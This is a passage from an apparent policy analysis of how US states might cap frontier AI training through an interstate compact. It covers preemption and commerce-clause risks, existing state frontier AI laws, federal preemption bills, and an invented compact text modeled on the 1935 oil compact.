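States that wanted to limit frontier training could therefore ask Congress to consent to a compact, make one without consent, or pass matching laws. Each route would have to withstand claims that federal law preempts (displaces) the states' rules and that the rules burden interstate commerce. Even where Congress has not acted, courts hold that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or impose burdens on commerce that clearly exceed the local benefits.

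| | Compact with consent | Compact without consent | Matching state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | The compact is federal law, so only Congress could displace it | Any conflicting federal law displaces the limits | Any conflicting federal law displaces the limits |
| Interstate commerce | Strong defence, if the consent plainly covers limits on training | No special defence | No special defence |
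| Other legal risk | Congress may attach conditions or withdraw its consent | Companies could argue that the compact needed consent | Small, if the states set up no joint body |
| Who can stop it at the start | Congress or the president | Each state's legislature or governor | Each state's legislature or governor |

The commerce objection is weaker than it used to be. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, although most of the farmers who had to change their methods were in other states. The Court declined to strike down the law merely because it affected conduct elsewhere. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier cites legal scholars who doubt how much remains of the rule against regulating other states' affairs. A ban on selling models trained above a certain size would resemble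 the pork law, but a law punishing a company for training a model it never offered in the state would be much harder to defend.

Congressional consent offers the best legal protection but would be very hard to get. Congress normally gives it in a law or joint resolution that the president can veto, and President Trump opposes far milder state AI rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. If every member voted and every Democrat supported overriding a veto, they would still need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

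A compact without Congress's consent would have little more legal force than matching state laws. Its main benefit would be a permanent staff who could test models for several states at once, but it would also give companies another argument in court. The states have so far chosen matching laws.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have laws on the safety of frontier models. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* give their dates and duties:

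| State | Signed | Start | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Illinois (SB 315) | July 2026 | Audits begin in 2028 | The same, plus a yearly audit by an outside firm |

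All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer that passes this threshold only has to start publishing and reporting, and may then train a model a hundred times larger, whereas a Texas oil well had to stop producing when it reached its allowable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks.

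According to Mondaq, the laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based. They also have much in common, because Illinois modeled its law on California's. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and said that the three states were starting to create "a de facto national framework". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls the process "reverse federalism". He has an interest in presenting it this way, since one set of disclosure rules is cheaper for OpenAI than fifty and does not restrict what it trains.

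The three states also prepared for a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), developers can meet some of the state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. This works well for reports and safety frameworks, since one document can satisfy several governments. States that capped training could not use this arrangement for their caps unless the federal government had a cap too.

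### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times but has not done so. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then tried to act alone. On December 11, 2025, he issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and states with such laws risked losing some broadband grants. But an executive order directs federal officials, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that state AI laws generally remain in force unless Congress acts.

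The order has produced no court ruling against a state. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law. The two accounts conflict on the department's role. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no such power.

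Political pressure may have done more than the threat of lawsuits. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

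In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a national AI law. For three years it would have frozen state laws on how developers build AI systems, while letting states regulate how people use them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The freeze would have ruled out a compact to limit training. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the draft's safety rules were the best yet proposed at the federal level, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

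The two representatives narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Bullock then called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a press release posted by Capitol Releases. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

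The bill does not mention state caps on training. On a plain reading, a state could forbid training runs above a certain size, but it could not make a developer get outside approval before a run. It also could not require a developer to disclose information about a model's training in order to reduce catastrophic risk, so it would lack the reports it needed to enforce a cap. A company could also argue that the cap interfered with the bill's own system for stopping dangerous work. Under that system, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

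On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November. The bill will lapse unless someone reintroduces it in the Congress that meets in January 2027. If the outline became law, it would leave the most room for state limits, although courts would have to decide whether a cap on training counts as a stronger version of a disclosure law.

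Not everyone who defends state AI regulation wants states to control frontier training. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, at a Washington panel on December 1, opposed broad preemption but said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A compact on training would be meant to reduce those same risks.

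### The oil compact rewritten for AI training

The wording below is invented. It follows the 1935 articles as closely as the subject allows.

**Article I.** *This compact takes effect when Congress has consented and any three of California, New York, Illinois, Texas and Washington have ratified it.* This compact could start without California, just as the oil compact could have started without Texas. The member states could still regulate what California's companies sold to their residents, but they would lack the state best placed to inspect those companies' offices. If the article required California to ratify, it could demand concessions from the other states first.

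**Article II.** *The purpose of this compact is to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI models, from any cause.* The states could borrow the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This would tie the compact to safety, as "physical waste" tied the oil compact to conservation. But nobody can yet calculate how large a training run can be before it becomes dangerous, whereas an engineer could work out how fast a well could run without losing oil.

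**Article III.** *Within a reasonable time, each state will pass or keep laws requiring safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, and forbidding training runs above a limit that the state sets.* Illinois already requires the first three, and California and New York require the first two. The limit would be new, but a state could set it too high to restrain anyone. If the compact named a number instead, members would need to amend the compact, and probably ratify it again, each time better training methods made the number obsolete.

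**Article IV.** *Each state will deny access to its market to any model trained in violation of its own valid limits.* If Illinois were the only state with a limit of 10^27 operations, New York could still admit models that broke it. The states could fix this by promising to enforce each other's limits, which the oil states never did. Even then, the AI compact would have no equivalent of the federal ban on hot oil. A state could fine a company for offering a banned model to its residents over the internet, but it could hardly stop them from downloading an open-weight model from abroad.

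**Article V.** *It is not the purpose of this compact to protect any developer from competition.* This would answer critics who suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that keep others out. Like the original disclaimer about prices, it covers only the compact's purpose. A cap would still stop smaller companies from overtaking the leaders by training larger models, even if the states didn't intend that. As in oil, companies would be protected from antitrust law when they obeyed a state's cap, but not if they privately agreed to train even less.

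**Article VI.** *A commission with one representative from each state will test models and recommend a common limit.* The commission could supply the shared number that the oil states got from the Bureau of Mines. It would need far more than the Compact Commission's five staff, as well as access to unreleased models, which the 1935 wording would not give it. If it only made recommendations, the states would have a good argument under *U.S. Steel* that they did not need Congress's consent.

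**Articles VII and VIII.** *No state owes another money for breaking this compact, and any state may leave on sixty days' notice.* Many frontier training runs last longer than sixty days. A state could give notice while a company was still preparing its run and leave the compact before the run broke any limit. A two-year notice period would make the promises more credible, but it would weaken the argument that the compact doesn't need Congress's consent, since Powell relied partly on each state's freedom to leave.

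### Votes in a compact dominated by California

The oil states needed a majority of members and a majority of output to act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based in California, so a similar rule based on the size of each state's developers would give California nearly all the weight. The table shows the alternatives for a hypothetical compact of California, New York, Illinois, Connecticut and Utah, with populations from the 2020 census.

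| Basis for the second majority | California's share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developers based in each state | Nearly 100% | California can block everything |
| Computation in each state's data centres | Much lower, as many of the largest are elsewhere | States gain votes by attracting data centres |
| Population | 49.8% | The other four can just outvote California |
| None, with one vote per state | 20% | Any three states can act |

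Weighting votes by population seems best, because an AI disaster could harm people in any state, including those with no AI developers. But California would bear most of the losses in jobs and tax revenue, and might not join a body in which the other states could outvote it. If only the three states with frontier AI laws joined, California would have 54.5 percent of their combined population and keep its veto. As in the oil compact, the veto would matter little as long as the commission could only make recommendations.

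### Whether training would move

Oil fields such as East Texas are fixed in place, but an AI company can train its models in another state without moving its researchers. OpenAI, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses a huge data centre in Abilene, Texas. A limit that applied only to data centres in member states would therefore mostly change where companies built them.

Members would do better to regulate access to their customers, as their current laws do. Suppose a company earns a fraction *m* of its profit in the member states, and obeying the limit everywhere would cost it a fraction *c* of its total profit. It will obey if

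*c* < *m*

and otherwise earn more by leaving those states. California, New York and Illinois had about 22 percent of the American population in 2020. If the company earns half its profit in the United States, spread evenly by population, *m* is about 11 percent.

Publishing a safety framework costs a large developer far less than 11 percent of its profit, so developers have good reason to accept the present laws. A cap that left a company a generation behind its rivals could easily cost more than 11 percent, and adding Texas would raise *m* only to about 15 percent. The cap would cost much less if all the rivals obeyed it, since none would fall behind, but each company would need to believe that the others were staying under it.

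Member states also could not use access to their customers to restrict a model that a company keeps for its own research. The company could train the model in Texas and use it to develop the next one without ever offering it to customers in Illinois. Member states could bar all of the company's products until it stopped, but that is the kind of control over conduct in other states that courts are most likely to reject unless Congress has clearly authorised it.

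Congress could close both gaps by consenting to the compact and banning the sale nationwide of models that broke its limits. A Congress willing to do that might prefer to set the limit itself. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the superintelligence bill from Casar and Sanders would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists, and another bill, not yet introduced, would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. In 1935 the states already had commissions that regulated oil wells, and most of them wanted to keep the federal government from regulating oil output. No state yet has an agency that limits training, so Congress has less reason to work through the states. A compact might still appeal to a divided Congress, because members who would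 never vote for a national cap might let California and New York try their own.
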